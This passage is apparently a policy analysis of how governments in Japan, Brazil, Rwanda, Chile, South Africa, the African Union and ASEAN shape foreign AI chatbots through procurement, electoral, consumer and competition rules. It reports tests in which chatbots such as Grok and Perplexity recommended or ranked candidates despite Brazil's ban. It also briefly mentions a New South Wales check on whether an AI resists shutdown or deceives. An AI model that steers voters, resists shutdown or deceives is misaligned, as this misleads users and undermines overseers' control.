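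Ordinary procurement law in Kenya, Rwanda or South Africa already lets a ministry specify what it wants from an AI product and reject one that falls short, without special AI rules. The ministry still has to know what to ask for and have people who can test it, which is difficult. There seems to be no public example of a foreign developer changing its main model to win a government contract in any of these countries.

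### Japan's guideline

Japan's rules specify in far more detail what officials should ask for. They are set out in the Digital Agency's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026), a guideline on how ministries buy and use generative AI, which took full effect on 1 September 2026. It binds officials but does not directly bind suppliers, so officials have to secure suppliers' cooperation through tenders, contracts and supervision.

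The guideline distinguishes three ways a ministry can acquire a system: accepting a company's standard terms, negotiating an individual contract on top of them, or commissioning its own system. Under standard terms alone, officials normally may not enter confidential information. If a ministry needs requirements that the standard terms lack, under the guideline it should consider one of the other two routes.

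A checklist then lists 33 requirements for the tender. Twenty are normally compulsory, seven apply in particular cases, such as when the public will use the system, and six can earn a bidder extra points. The compulsory ones include limits on harmful output, disclosure of the model's version, and a design that makes it easy to change suppliers. Producing answers suited to Japanese language and culture only earns extra points, although for a country with a smaller language this might be the most important requirement.

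The checklist also suggests what evidence to request. A bidder might show benchmark scores or explain how the system refuses harmful prompts in testing. To check factual accuracy, the bidder might compare the system's answers with a second model's answers to the same questions. Hamamoto (2026), in *Reading DS-920, Japan's Government Guideline for Procuring Generative AI*, notes that the suggested evidence on bias includes the AI rules of the country where the model's developer is based. A buyer could use those rules to look for topics that a foreign government makes a model avoid.

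Before release, officials write test scenarios and check that the system works reliably, meets the specification and does not produce inappropriate or biased answers. The guideline suggests using several independent groups of testers from inside and outside the ministry, and says members of the public may take part when the system is meant for them. After release, officials monitor the system's output, for example by sampling the logs. After a major update or extensive further training, they must recheck the model's quality, bias, security and cost before users receive the new version.

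Nine further items concern the contract. One covers the supplier's duties after a serious failure, which are to limit the damage, find and correct the cause and, where necessary, accept an audit. The supplier may also have to provide data within a reasonable scope, which can include training data and algorithms. None of the nine covers withholding payment, so a ministry would have to rely on its ordinary contract forms for that.

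The Digital Agency warns that suppliers may be unable to guarantee a given level of accuracy when it depends on the underlying model. It recommends that buyers then pay for technical help to improve performance instead of demanding a guaranteed result. The contract can still require the supplier to deliver instructions, test scenarios and settings. Even a large and wealthy buyer therefore has more control over the software around a model than over the model itself.

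The guideline has been in full effect for only three months, and there is no public evidence yet that it has made a foreign developer change a model. Schwab and colleagues note that its requirements bind only those who sell to the government. But a Japanese expert they interviewed said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so the checklist might influence other sales too.

### Why a smaller buyer may get less

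Japan offers suppliers a large market under one set of rules. According to MLex's *Japan foresees widespread government GenAI use by 2027*, about 90 percent of government agencies were using generative AI by September 2025. The Digital Agency runs an advice desk for ministries, and an expert board reviews projects likely to be high-risk, with help from Japan's AI safety institute.

Rwanda could adopt the checklist quickly, but it would have more trouble matching the market size and staff behind it. Suppose that keeping an old model version available, storing separate logs and answering auditors would cost a developer $2 million a year. If the developer earns a 20 percent profit on government sales, it needs $10 million of those sales a year to cover the cost. A ministry that spends $200,000 will probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

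Several ministries or countries could buy AI together, which would spread the cost of testing and make their business more valuable to suppliers. They could also hire a local firm to run an open-weight model. The firm could keep one version for as long as the buyers wanted and retrain it if necessary, although the model might be less capable than the best hosted ones.

A small government can at least require its own agencies to scrutinize AI systems. New South Wales, an Australian state, requires its agencies to use a framework to assess whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception. An agency that gets no satisfactory answer doesn't need the developer's agreement to reject the system, but it does need another way to get the work done.

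### Direct agreements with AI companies

Some governments deal directly with the AI developer. In February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on education, health and public services, the company's first agreement of this kind in Africa to cover several sectors. The health work includes Rwanda's plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts to reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Digital Watch's *Rwanda and Anthropic sign AI partnership* reports that government software developers will get access to Claude and the programming tool Claude Code, along with training, technical support and credits for using the models.

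Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic is public only through announcements, so outsiders cannot tell who drafted its terms or what happens if either side breaks them. *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, from Rwanda's technology ministry (MINICT), describes a framework for aligning support and deployment with national priorities and mentions a shared commitment to "responsible, human-centered, and locally relevant AI". The announcements do not describe a test that Claude must pass in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language, or a right to refuse an update.

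The Australian Government (2026) published its memorandum with Anthropic, which states the parties' "shared understanding and intent". Publication lets citizens see what their government has agreed to, but a statement of intent is not an enforceable duty. Rwanda's text may be more demanding, but the public can't check that until it is published.

Rwanda's agreement probably gives it little power over the model. The electoral commission in the earlier example could withhold money from its supplier. Rwanda has less to withhold because it is receiving credits, training and support, which the company could decline to renew. Changing supplier would also take time and money once government developers have built their software around Claude. The agreement may still benefit Rwanda by providing tools and skills that it could not otherwise afford.

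OpenAI has a similar programme, OpenAI for Countries. The company's localization policy determines what a national version may alter, and a partner government would need a contract to stop the company from changing that policy.

A government could ask for more in a particular project than in a general agreement. For example, before letting a public clinic use Claude to answer patients' questions, Rwanda's health ministry could require a test in Kinyarwanda, written by local doctors, and repeat it after each update. The ministry could enforce this without changing the memorandum because it controls whether public clinics use the tool.

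### How banks and hospitals pass duties to suppliers

A state can create a similar demand among private buyers by placing duties on local businesses that use AI. Suppose a bank in Jakarta uses a chatbot to answer questions about loans. The financial regulator requires the bank to control the risk of wrong answers, and the bank writes that duty into its contract with the local software firm that built the chatbot. The firm asks the Californian developer of the underlying model how the model was trained, and the developer refers it to the standard terms. The firm then changes the part it controls, making the chatbot take every interest rate from the bank's database. Customers get better answers, although the regulator never contacted the developer.

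Financial regulators already use this method for other technology. Singapore's central bank requires banks' contracts for important outsourced services to allow audits by the bank and the regulator. Indonesia's regulator requires banks to ensure that its inspectors have access to their technology suppliers. Such rules can help a bank bargain, because it can truthfully tell a supplier that it is not allowed to sign without an audit clause. If forty banks make the same demand, a developer may find it worthwhile to offer them a special version.

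Schwab and colleagues found that financial guidance can be enforceable without a statute behind it. All five financial instruments in their study are soft law, but they classed 15 of the 21 provisions as enforceable in practice. If a bank ignores its supervisor's guidance, the supervisor will probably ask about it at their next meeting. The supervisor already has the bank on its register and usually has other powers over it, whereas a ministry that publishes advice for everyone has no such relationship with the businesses that read it.

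Whether a provision is enforceable depends more on who wrote it than on its wording. Of the five financial documents, India's contributed none of the 15 enforceable provisions because an advisory committee wrote it rather than the supervisor. The other four came from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel. Under the Emirati guidance, financial firms are to have qualified outsiders review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. None of the five came from Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia, so the finding is better evidence of what supervisors there could do than of what they have done. The classification is based on the documents and the relationships behind them, not on how many banks complied.

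Procurement rules and duties on local businesses rarely apply to the AI model. The study found a total of 97 provisions in instruments that govern a single field, such as finance, health or elections. Only 25 of them apply to providers, and only four call for evaluating the general-purpose model itself. Three of those four are Singaporean, one is British, and none is enforceable.

Hospitals have their own reasons to make demands of AI suppliers, such as the duty under Vietnam's AI law to compensate patients first. But a rural clinic might have to choose between the supplier's standard contract and no AI system, so a strict rule could leave its patients waiting longer for care.

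A deployer can also comply without improving anything. The Jakarta bank could add a warning that answers may be wrong, collect a certificate from its supplier and file both for the next inspection. To prevent this, the regulator would have to test the chatbot with questions about loans as well as read the bank's file.

### Chile's shop chatbots

A Chilean expert told Schwab and colleagues that shop chatbots began to identify themselves as AI after a recommendation from a consumer agency. This is the best available example of soft guidance that changed what customers see.

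Shops could easily follow the recommendation because they control their own chat windows and can add a line saying "I am a virtual assistant" without the developer's help. If the agency had instead asked them to make their chatbots give correct advice about refunds, they would have needed tests and perhaps a different model, and many would probably have found reasons to delay.

The interviewee thought that authorities that know their sector can keep up with technology better than a legislature can, but accepted that relying on them is less democratic. Parliament never voted on the recommendation, and a shop that disagrees with informal guidance may have no formal decision to appeal. This matters little for a one-line label, but it would matter much more if an agency used the same informal pressure to decide which political questions a shop's chatbot could answer.

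Researchers should be able to check whether the agency caused the change. Some retailers, such as Falabella, sell in Chile, Peru and Colombia. They could compare old copies of these retailers' sites to see whether the labels appeared in Chile first, soon after the recommendation.

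## Election, consumer and competition authorities

Chile's consumer agency could only recommend that shops label their chatbots. Other long-established authorities can issue binding rules and orders without waiting for an AI law. By July 2026, Brazil's general AI bill had been pending in the Chamber of Deputies for more than a year and a half. The country's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) held a public hearing on its own AI rules on 4 February 2026 and approved them on 2 March. The court could act this quickly because a 1997 law requires it to issue all its instructions for an election by 5 March of the election year.

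### What chatbots may say about candidates

The rules, in the TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), contain the closest real counterpart to the imaginary election law. Companies that offer AI systems to the public may not do any of the following, even when a user asks:

- rank, recommend, suggest or prioritise candidates or parties
- give opinions, recommend a vote, or favour or disfavour anyone, directly or indirectly
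- create or alter pictures or videos to show a candidate in a scene of sex or nudity
- write election advertising that amounts to political violence against women

This clause of the electoral court's instrument applies directly to the provider of the chatbot, which for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is also the developer. Schwab and colleagues described the instrument as applying to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, which is true of its older rules on labelling but not of this clause.

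The other AI rules mostly concern what people post.

| Rule | Who has to obey | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Label synthetic images, sound and video in campaign material, and name the technology | Whoever is responsible for the material | Immediate removal, on the platform's own initiative or by court order |
| Post no new synthetic content showing candidates or public figures from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, even with a label | Anyone who posts, reposts or promotes it | Immediate removal, as above |
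| Take down copies of content that an electoral court has already ordered removed | Platforms that know of the decision | Joint liability if they do not act at once |
| Give no voting advice | Providers of AI systems | No specific penalty |

*Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections* (Richter, 2026) reported that the judges were unanimous. "Immediate" is not defined in hours, so the deadline in each case depends on the judge's order.

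If a candidate complains that a video is fake but would find the manipulation too hard to prove, the judge can require the person who posted it to show how they made it and that it is truthful. The court can then order a platform to remove the video. A candidate who complains that a chatbot recommended a rival gets much less help, because the rule on shifting the burden of proof does not cover voting advice and there is no post to remove.

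The resolution adds a daily fine in only one place, an article that does not cover chatbots. A judge could probably still order a provider to stop giving voting advice and fine it for each day it disobeyed, as the Supreme Court did with X in 2024, but the fines could start only after the provider ignored the order. Justice Nunes Marques, who drafted the changes, told his colleagues that he did not intend them as a package of threats and punishments.

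### What the companies told the court

In late July, the TSE's *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026* (2026) gave internet companies detailed instructions for the compliance plans that the resolution required. Mendes (2026) reported in *Planos de big techs ao TSE citam rótulos para IA* that eleven platforms had filed plans, which mentioned labels for AI content and ways to avoid recommending how to vote. OpenAI filed on 16 August, seven weeks before the first round of voting on 4 October.

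Under the resolution, companies must file a plan to obtain two registrations connected with paid political content, which gives those that sell political advertising a good reason to file. OpenAI prohibits political advertisements and X does not accept them in Brazil, so neither would lose much by going without the registrations. Both filed anyway, perhaps because preparing a plan is much less of a burden than a dispute with this court could be.

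OpenAI's *Plano de Conformidade* (2026) tells the court that ChatGPT meets the ban on voting advice through several layers of safeguards instead of a single election filter. The first is the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The others include policies against mass campaign messages, training to refuse prohibited requests, and software that detects misuse. The plan cites the December 2025 Model Spec, which predates the Brazilian court's rule, so the rule cannot have caused anything in that version.

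The Model Spec and the Brazilian rule may also conflict. The Model Spec tells ChatGPT to be objective and not to avoid a subject merely because it is politically sensitive. If a voter asks who the best candidate is, ChatGPT could decline to choose and summarise the polls with the leader first. This answer would follow OpenAI's policy but might count as ranking candidates under Brazilian law.

The plan largely leaves out the API, through which other businesses build products on OpenAI's models. The plan's rationale is that those businesses are responsible for obeying the rule, since OpenAI does not control what they add. A Brazilian newspaper with a GPT-based election assistant would therefore have to write its own instructions and filters, but the court could at least easily enforce the rule against the newspaper.

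A local representative may have no control over the AI model a regulator wants changed. Brazil suspended X in 2024 partly to make it appoint a representative. In its *Plano de Conformidade* (2026), X Brasil, based in São Paulo, describes itself as independent of SpaceXAI, the American company that runs Grok, and states that it has no technical or legal means of intervening in how Grok works. It can receive an order and pass it on. A court could still pressure X Brasil through its money and staff, but any change to Grok has to come from the United States.

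The same plan assesses twelve risks to the election and rates each "low" or "negligible" after accounting for X's safeguards. None of the twelve is specifically the risk that Grok might recommend a candidate, though the plan covers Grok's safeguards elsewhere.

### How the chatbots answered voters

The best public measurements come from *Boca de IA* (2026), a study by the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio). In May 2026 the researchers opened a new free account with each of seven chatbots and asked twelve questions, each in a fresh conversation. The questions included whom to vote for as president, who would be the best governor in each of five states, and whether Brazil's voting machines are reliable. The researchers compared the answers with those from a similar test in March. The table gives the share of answers that ranked or prioritised candidates.

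| Chatbot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0% | 100% |
| ChatGPT | 82% | 91% |
| Gemini | 91% | 91% |
| Perplexity | 100% | 91% |
| Grok | 100% | 82% |
| Claude | 17% | 55% |
| DeepSeek | 73% | 36% |
| Average | 66% | 78% |

Ranking of candidates increased after the court banned it, as ITS Rio stresses, but Meta AI accounts for the whole increase. Without Meta AI, the average falls from 77 to 74 percent. In March, Meta AI blocked questions about the election. In early April, Meta replaced its Llama model with Muse, and in May every Meta AI answer that the researchers assessed contained a list, table or ranking of candidates. The new model is the most likely reason. If so, Meta lost a working safeguard during an ordinary update, a month after the rule took effect.

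The other changes are too small to say much about. The percentages for May are consistent with eleven answers per chatbot, so a single answer moves the result by nine points. Chance alone would produce a difference like DeepSeek's fall, from eight answers in eleven to four, about one time in five. Even a chatbot with no violations in eleven random questions could have a true violation rate as high as 24 percent.

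The March test is also a doubtful baseline. The May study describes it as predating the rule, but ITS Rio's report on the test already discusses the rule, which the court approved on March 2.

The average of 78 percent also depends on a very broad definition of ranking. Because there was no settled case law, the researchers counted any ordering of candidates, whatever the criterion. Their examples range from cautious answers to something close to an endorsement:

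- DeepSeek declined to recommend anyone for governor of São Paulo and sent the user to the electoral courts' websites.
- Claude and ChatGPT declined to name the best presidential candidate, then listed the main contenders and described the polls.
- Perplexity called Tarcísio de Freitas "the strongest name" for governor of São Paulo and cited a betting market that gave him an 82.5 percent chance.
- Grok, asked about crime, offered a "practical recommendation" to consider Ronaldo Caiado as the candidate with the best proven record of reducing violence in a state.

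Grok's answer seems to break the rule however it is read, and Perplexity's probably does too. Brazil had also banned trading in election betting contracts in April, so Perplexity relied on a market that could not legally operate there. Whether Claude's and ChatGPT's answers break the rule depends on how a judge reads "prioritise" and "indirectly".

ITS Rio found factual errors in 4 percent of answers, but that figure may be too low. The study does not list Claude among the chatbots that made errors, yet in its printed answer Claude told the user in a single sentence that the year was 2026 and that the election would be in October 2026, "not this year".

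Other tests found similar problems before and after the companies filed their plans. In April, AFP found that chatbots were still answering questions about the best candidate, as reported in The Star's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026). *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo* (Lopes, 2026), published on 21 August, five days after OpenAI filed, reported that the campaign group Eko had found chatbots getting election facts wrong and even suggesting candidates. The newspaper's own test found differences between the platforms.

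### How far the election rule reached

The compliance plans are a level 1 effect and are easy to attribute to the court because they address its instructions article by article. The evidence for a level 3 effect is weak. Gemini referred users to official sources in 58 percent of its answers in May, up from 8 percent in March, which is what the court would want. But Gemini still ranked candidates in the same answers, and no one appears to have checked whether it began referring voters to election authorities in other countries. OpenAI and other companies already had policies on political neutrality, so a chatbot's refusal to endorse a candidate does not show that Brazil changed anything.

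At the next election, researchers could settle this by asking the same questions about Brazilian candidates, in Brazilian Portuguese, from ordinary accounts in São Paulo and Lisbon, and comparing the answers.

A copy of the May study carries the file number of a federal prosecutors' proceeding, so prosecutors had at least some evidence. Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026) reports that in September they were investigating large technology companies and asked the electoral court about its meetings with AI platforms. Five days before the vote, Archegas (2026) wrote in *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* about novel interpretations of the AI rules and difficulties in applying them. It is unclear whether any court issued an order against a chatbot provider, or fined one, for giving voting advice.

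The rule was so broad that an order under it would have been hard to write. A chatbot that accurately reports a candidate's criminal conviction has "disfavoured" that candidate. One that lists only the leading candidates has favoured them over candidates such as Samara Martins and Rui Costa Pimenta, whom most chatbots in the ITS Rio study rarely mentioned. A provider could reduce such omissions by listing every registered candidate in alphabetical order, which would need only a standing instruction and the court's own data. But it could avoid disfavouring candidates through accurate reporting only by refusing to discuss candidates at all, and voters would then lose accurate information as well as bad advice.

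In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, a joint note by researchers from three civil-society groups, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) saw important advances and problems in the changes. The court has good reason to stop a company from steering millions of private conversations towards one candidate, but less reason to stop a chatbot from repeating a poll that every newspaper prints. A ban limited to recommendations and unsupported claims about candidates would address most of the court's concerns and be easier for a regulator to test.

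### Protecting children and consumers

In August 2025 Brazil's attorney general's office, which represents the federal government in legal matters, demanded that Meta immediately remove chatbots that looked and talked like children and took part in sexual conversations. Users had created them with AI Studio, Meta's tool for making chatbot characters. The demand was an extrajudicial notice, a formal letter that a government or private party can send before going to court. It needs no new law and can go out within days of a news report. But it is not a court order, so if the company refuses, the government has to sue.

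A demand to remove particular characters works much like an order to remove posts. Meta could delete every character officials named, and its model could still play a similar one for the next user.

Brazil has since given regulators a stronger basis for action through Law 15.211 of 2025, a law on protecting children online that took effect in March 2026. It covers digital products that children are likely to use, wherever the supplier is based, so it can apply to a general chatbot even though it is not an AI law. Foreign suppliers must have a representative in Brazil. The data protection authority, the ANPD, can impose fines of up to 10 percent of a group's revenue in Brazil, capped at R$50 million per violation, and a court can suspend the service.

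Some duties under the law, such as checking ages and offering parental controls, require fixed features that an inspector can see by opening the app. These features would be level 3 effects if a company introduced them only in Brazil. Companies are also expected to prevent sexual exploitation and other harms through the design of their products. For a chatbot, that means changing what it will say to a child, and the ANPD would need conversations from realistic test accounts to find out whether a company had done so.

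A separate bill would extend the rights of people who buy or use AI products. A Chamber committee approved it on 23 June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The bill combines three earlier proposals and must still pass the rest of Congress. Its main duties would fall on different companies and have quite different effects.

| Duty in the bill | Who could carry it out | Likely change to the product |
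|---|---|---|
| Tell consumers when they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content | The local business or the provider | A visible notice |
| Explain an automated decision, such as a refused loan, and let a person review it | Mostly the local business | A human check after the model's decision |
| Delete a consumer's data from the sets used to train or run AI, with an exception for credit data | Whoever holds the data | None to a model that has already learned from the data |
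| Avoid discrimination, and audit for it | The business, with the provider's help | Possibly different answers, if someone acts on the audit |

A bank could arrange the human review without asking a Californian developer for anything. It might struggle to explain a decision made by a rented model, and the bill also protects trade secrets. That would give the bank a good reason to use a simpler model for loans, which could help the customer more than a guessed explanation.

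### WhatsApp's ban on rival chatbots

Competition authorities have obtained some of the clearest changes from foreign AI companies, although they generally do not try to control what a model says. In October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses to bar companies from offering general-purpose chatbots through the app from 15 January 2026, while Meta's own assistant would remain. In Brazil, where WhatsApp is the usual way to send messages, this would have cut chatbot companies off from many of their users.

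Two of them, Luzia and Zapia, complained to Brazil's competition authority, Cade. In January Cade opened an investigation and ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in the meantime. Interim orders like this are useful because a full competition case can take years, and by then the rivals may have lost their customers or closed. To issue the order, Cade needed enough evidence of a likely violation and of harm that a later decision could not repair, but it did not have to prove that Meta had broken the law.

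Meta responded by exempting people with Brazilian phone numbers from the ban, as it had already done in Italy after a similar order there. The order's effect is easy to identify, because a user with a Brazilian number could keep a chatbot that a user with an Argentine number would lose. Meta could apply the ban by country code without changing a model. It later said it would let rival chatbots operate on WhatsApp in Brazil for a fee.

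This is a level 2 effect because it kept other companies' services available. Meta AI's answers did not change. The fee may matter as much as the original ban, because it still shuts out small companies that cannot afford it. If Cade objected to the fee, it would have to judge whether the price was fair, which is slower and harder than checking whether a chatbot still works.

### South Africa's inquiry into news and platforms

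South Africa's Competition Commission used another power, the market inquiry, to examine how search engines, social media and AI companies affect the news business. Through an inquiry, the commission can recommend or impose remedies if it finds that a feature of a market harms competition, even without finding that any particular company broke the law.

The inquiry ended in November 2025 with a package worth R688 million (about $40 million) from Google over five years, mostly to support South African news media. AI companies agreed to give publishers more control over how their articles are used and to offer them training and other help.

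The money is a level 1 effect. It may keep newspapers open, but it does not require Gemini to change its answers about South Africa. The publishers' controls could affect answers indirectly. A chatbot's answers might improve if the best South African newspapers let it search their articles in return for payment or links, but if they kept their articles out, it might rely on foreign reports and weaker websites instead. Publishers would make that choice, and the commission would have no particular answer to enforce.

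A publisher can check whether a company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, still visits its site, but it can't easily check whether the company got the same article from a copy elsewhere. Articles already used to train a model before the inquiry also remain a problem, for the same reason as the personal data in the ANPD's case against Meta.

### Brazil's digital markets bill

Cade had to act quickly on WhatsApp because Meta's new terms were about to take effect. A bill that Brazil's lower house passed on 3 December 2026 would let Cade set rules for the largest technology companies in advance. According to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, a new unit inside Cade would gather evidence on a company designated as "systemically relevant" and on the special duties it should have. Cade's tribunal would make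 the final decision. The duties could include making the company's systems work with those of other companies (interoperability).

The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) names Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft as companies that the bill could cover. The Senate still has to vote on the bill, and the United States has pressured Brazil over it.

The amendments that deputies rejected show how much power Cade would have:

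- Cade could designate a company without first convicting it of breaking competition law.
- A designation could cover a whole corporate group, so one for Meta could include both WhatsApp and Meta AI.
- Cade would not need Congress to approve a designation.
- The duties listed in the bill would be examples, which leaves Cade free to write new ones.

Deputies also rejected a proposal to stop companies charging for interoperability. Even if a future order opened WhatsApp to rival chatbots, Cade might therefore still have to dispute with Meta how much it could charge them.

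A government might want to use Cade's power to write new duties for other purposes, such as making a chatbot more respectful of officials. Cade would have trouble justifying that as a competition measure, and a court could overturn it. Cade also has no obvious power to impose some more useful demands, such as making Gemini stop inventing quotations from election candidates, because a chatbot can do that even in a perfectly competitive market. The electoral court could prohibit invented quotations during a campaign, but it has no authority over a chatbot's bad medical advice. Each authority can act quickly within its own field because a legislature has already defined that field, but a harm outside all of their fields still requires a new law.

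More competition could also make the electoral court's work harder. If ten chatbots operated inside WhatsApp, the court would have ten providers to test, and some may have no office in Brazil. But they would all depend on Meta for access, so the court might be able to order Meta to block Brazilian numbers from using any chatbot that kept breaking the election rules. Meta has staff and money in Brazil, and it has already shown it can change chatbot access by country code. Cade would have to make sure Meta did not use such orders as an excuse to remove its competitors.

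## Continental strategies and regional agreements

Brazil's electoral court and competition authority each acted for only one country, but Brazil is one of ChatGPT's largest markets. Rwanda, Laos and Paraguay have much smaller markets to withhold from a foreign company. Such countries could have more influence if they acted together. The African Union (AU), with 55 members, and ASEAN, with eleven, have both produced common texts on AI and digital trade, and Latin American ministers have signed joint declarations.

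### How a regional text could bind a company

Suppose African governments wanted to apply the imaginary election law across the continent. A company in California would face an enforceable order only after five steps:

1. Governments adopt a common text.
2. Enough of them ratify it, which makes it binding on those that have.
3. Each of these countries writes the rule into national law.
4. Each gives some authority the power to test chatbots and punish breaches.
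5. One of those authorities brings a case against the company.

An EU regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, and the AI Office can itself act against the developer of a general-purpose model. The AU and ASEAN have no comparable office.

The table shows how far the main texts had come by early December 2026.

| Text | Status | What stops it from reaching a company |
|---|---|---|
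| AU Continental AI Strategy (2024) | Endorsed | It creates no legal duties |
| Malabo Convention (2014) | In force since 2023 | Most AU members have not ratified it |
| African digital trade protocol (2024) | Adopted | Too few ratifications |
| ASEAN guide to AI governance (2024) and generative AI supplement (2025) | Published | Both are voluntary |
| ASEAN AI Safety Network (2025) | Agreed by leaders | It appears to have no power over companies |
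| ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (2026) | Signed | Its AI provisions probably create no duties for companies |
| Latin American ministerial declarations (2023 and 2024) | Signed | They create no legal duties |

### The African Union's strategy and the Malabo Convention

The AU's Executive Council endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe four groups of risks that it identifies: environmental damage, such as electronic waste and data centers' strain on water supplies; faults in AI systems, including bias and poor data protection; wider effects such as unemployment; and threats to African values, including misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge. They call the strategy non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding instrument later. A developer whose chatbot invented a quotation from a candidate would therefore not have broken any rule,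 even though the quotation would fall within the last group of risks.

The strategy proposes a five-year implementation period from 2025 to 2030, according to the OECD. Little binding law had followed by July 2026, when Schwab and colleagues found no binding provisions on general-purpose AI in Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa.

The AU already had a binding treaty on personal data and cybersecurity, the Malabo Convention. It adopted the convention in 2014, but getting the 15 ratifications needed for it to take effect took nine years. Brookings' *Realizing Africa's digital trade potential under the AfCFTA* still counts only 15 ratifications. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were not among the first 15 countries to ratify.

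The convention requires its members to have a data protection law and an independent authority to enforce it. However, Kenya acted against Worldcoin, and Nigeria against Meta, without the convention. Rwanda did ratify the convention and passed a data protection law in 2021. The convention may have encouraged that law, but Rwanda's legislators also had the EU's GDPR as a model.

### The African digital trade protocol

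The African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA) aims to create a single African market. The African Union adopted the AfCFTA's digital trade protocol in February 2024 and eight annexes a year later. Chitongo (2026) explains in *AfCFTA Digital Trade Protocol* that the protocol takes effect 30 days after the 22nd country ratifies it.

That could take a long time. In September 2026, Africa Intelligence's *AfCFTA steps up efforts to secure support for its second phase* (2026) reported that the free trade area's secretariat was relying on Ghana and Kenya to help secure the first ratifications of its key protocols. Less than a week earlier, Somalia had become the 50th country to ratify the main agreement, according to Xinhua's *Somalia formally joins AfCFTA to drive continental trade growth* (2026). African governments have therefore been much quicker to join the free trade area than to accept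 its newer rules. Even if the 22nd ratification had come in early December 2026, members would have had until January 2032 to bring their national laws into line.

The annex on online safety would probably matter most to foreign AI companies. Under AfCFTA's *Compiled Annexes to the African Continental Free Trade Area Protocol* (2025), each member must make companies operating in its territory obey its online safety rules. It must also give a national authority the power to block, filter and remove illegal content. The annex's definition of child sexual abuse material includes computer-generated images, so it would cover some of the pictures that led three Asian governments to block Grok. The annex requires national authorities to cooperate across borders but leaves enforcement to each of them.

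A separate annex covers "emerging and advanced technologies", including AI, that businesses from member states use in digital trade. Under the annex, members are to harmonise their technical standards and consider a risk-based approach. If the Lagos company from the earlier example sold its tutoring app in Kenya, a common African standard could therefore cover the app, even though the underlying model came from California.

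The same annex bars members from treating each other's technology worse than their own. It does not extend this protection to American or Chinese technology, so Kenya could test an American model more strictly than a Nigerian one.

### Limits on demands for source code and local storage

The African Union's *Protocol to the Agreement Establishing the African Continental Free Trade Area* would also limit the requirements its members can impose on one another's software and businesses. Under Article 24, a country may not demand the source code of another member's software as a condition for its sale or use. Under Article 22, it may not require another member's businesses to use or locate servers on its territory, unless the requirement serves a legitimate public policy objective or essential security interests and restricts trade no more than necessary.

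Suppose Kenya and Nigeria had both ratified the protocol. Kenya could not ask for the tutoring app's source code before allowing it on sale. If the app gave pupils dangerous advice, a Kenyan regulator could demand the code for a specific investigation. It could also demand the code for a reason listed in the annex, such as protecting health or preventing fraud. For a demand under the annex, though, the regulator would have to show that it could handle a cybersecurity incident, and it would lose access if it failed to protect the code. A small office might struggle to meet that standard.

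The Conversation's *Digital trade protocol for Africa* warns that the source-code rule may make it harder for countries to regulate AI. The danger seems modest for foreign chatbots. The rule protects member states' businesses, so Kenya could still demand code from a company in California, although a bilateral trade deal with the United States might prevent it. Source code also reveals little about what a chatbot will say, because the answers depend mostly on the model's parameters. The annex defines source code as "programmed instructions written by a programmer", which seems to exclude parameters. To enforce the election law, a regulator needs to send a chatbot several hundred prompts, which the protocol does not prevent.

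The warning is more convincing for software whose rules people wrote by hand, such as a program that scores loan applicants, because the code could show exactly why the program rejected someone.

A foreign company might also be able to use the protocol to resist a member state's requirements. The definition of a protected business requires substantial operations in a member state but does not restrict who owns the business. An American company's subsidiary in Nairobi might therefore qualify when it did business in Rwanda. If Rwanda then required it to store personal data locally, the subsidiary could argue that Rwanda had broken Article 22. Only states can use the protocol's dispute procedure, so the subsidiary would have to persuade Kenya to bring the case. The source-code rule would help the subsidiary less, since its American parent would normally own the code.

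### ASEAN's guides and digital economy agreement

ASEAN published its *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* in February 2024 and a supplement on generative AI in January 2025. Both give voluntary advice to organisations that develop or use AI. In October 2025, ASEAN's leaders agreed to set up a regional AI safety network. The network could help members test models and share results, but a national authority would still have to order any change to a model.

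ASEAN's new trade agreement has more legal force. Ministers signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026. According to *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026), it is ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and includes rules on AI. Singapore's trade ministry said it would enter into force 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027.

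It is hard to tell what the agreement requires because the text was still not public the day after the signing (蕃新聞, *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布*, 2026). JETRO (2026), Japan's trade promotion agency, had expected cooperation on AI to focus on training and expertise instead of enforceable standards, because most members have no AI regulation. It also expected the agreement to protect companies from having to disclose source code, with exceptions for national security. In May, Singapore's trade ministry confirmed that the agreement covered both AI and source code (Abu Hassan, *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November*, 2026).

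If JETRO is right, the agreement may restrict what governments can demand from AI companies more than it restricts the companies. Business groups had lobbied for such limits. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European companies, proposed barring ASEAN members from using data localization as a cybersecurity tool. A clause like that could conflict with Vietnam's practice of threatening to make uncooperative foreign companies store data locally.

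The agreement lets ASEAN members that are ready begin a project without waiting for the others. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would keep the bloc from moving at the pace of its slowest member. This approach is sensible for introducing digital payments, which can start between two countries, but less useful for putting pressure on an AI company, which would face only the members that chose to take part.

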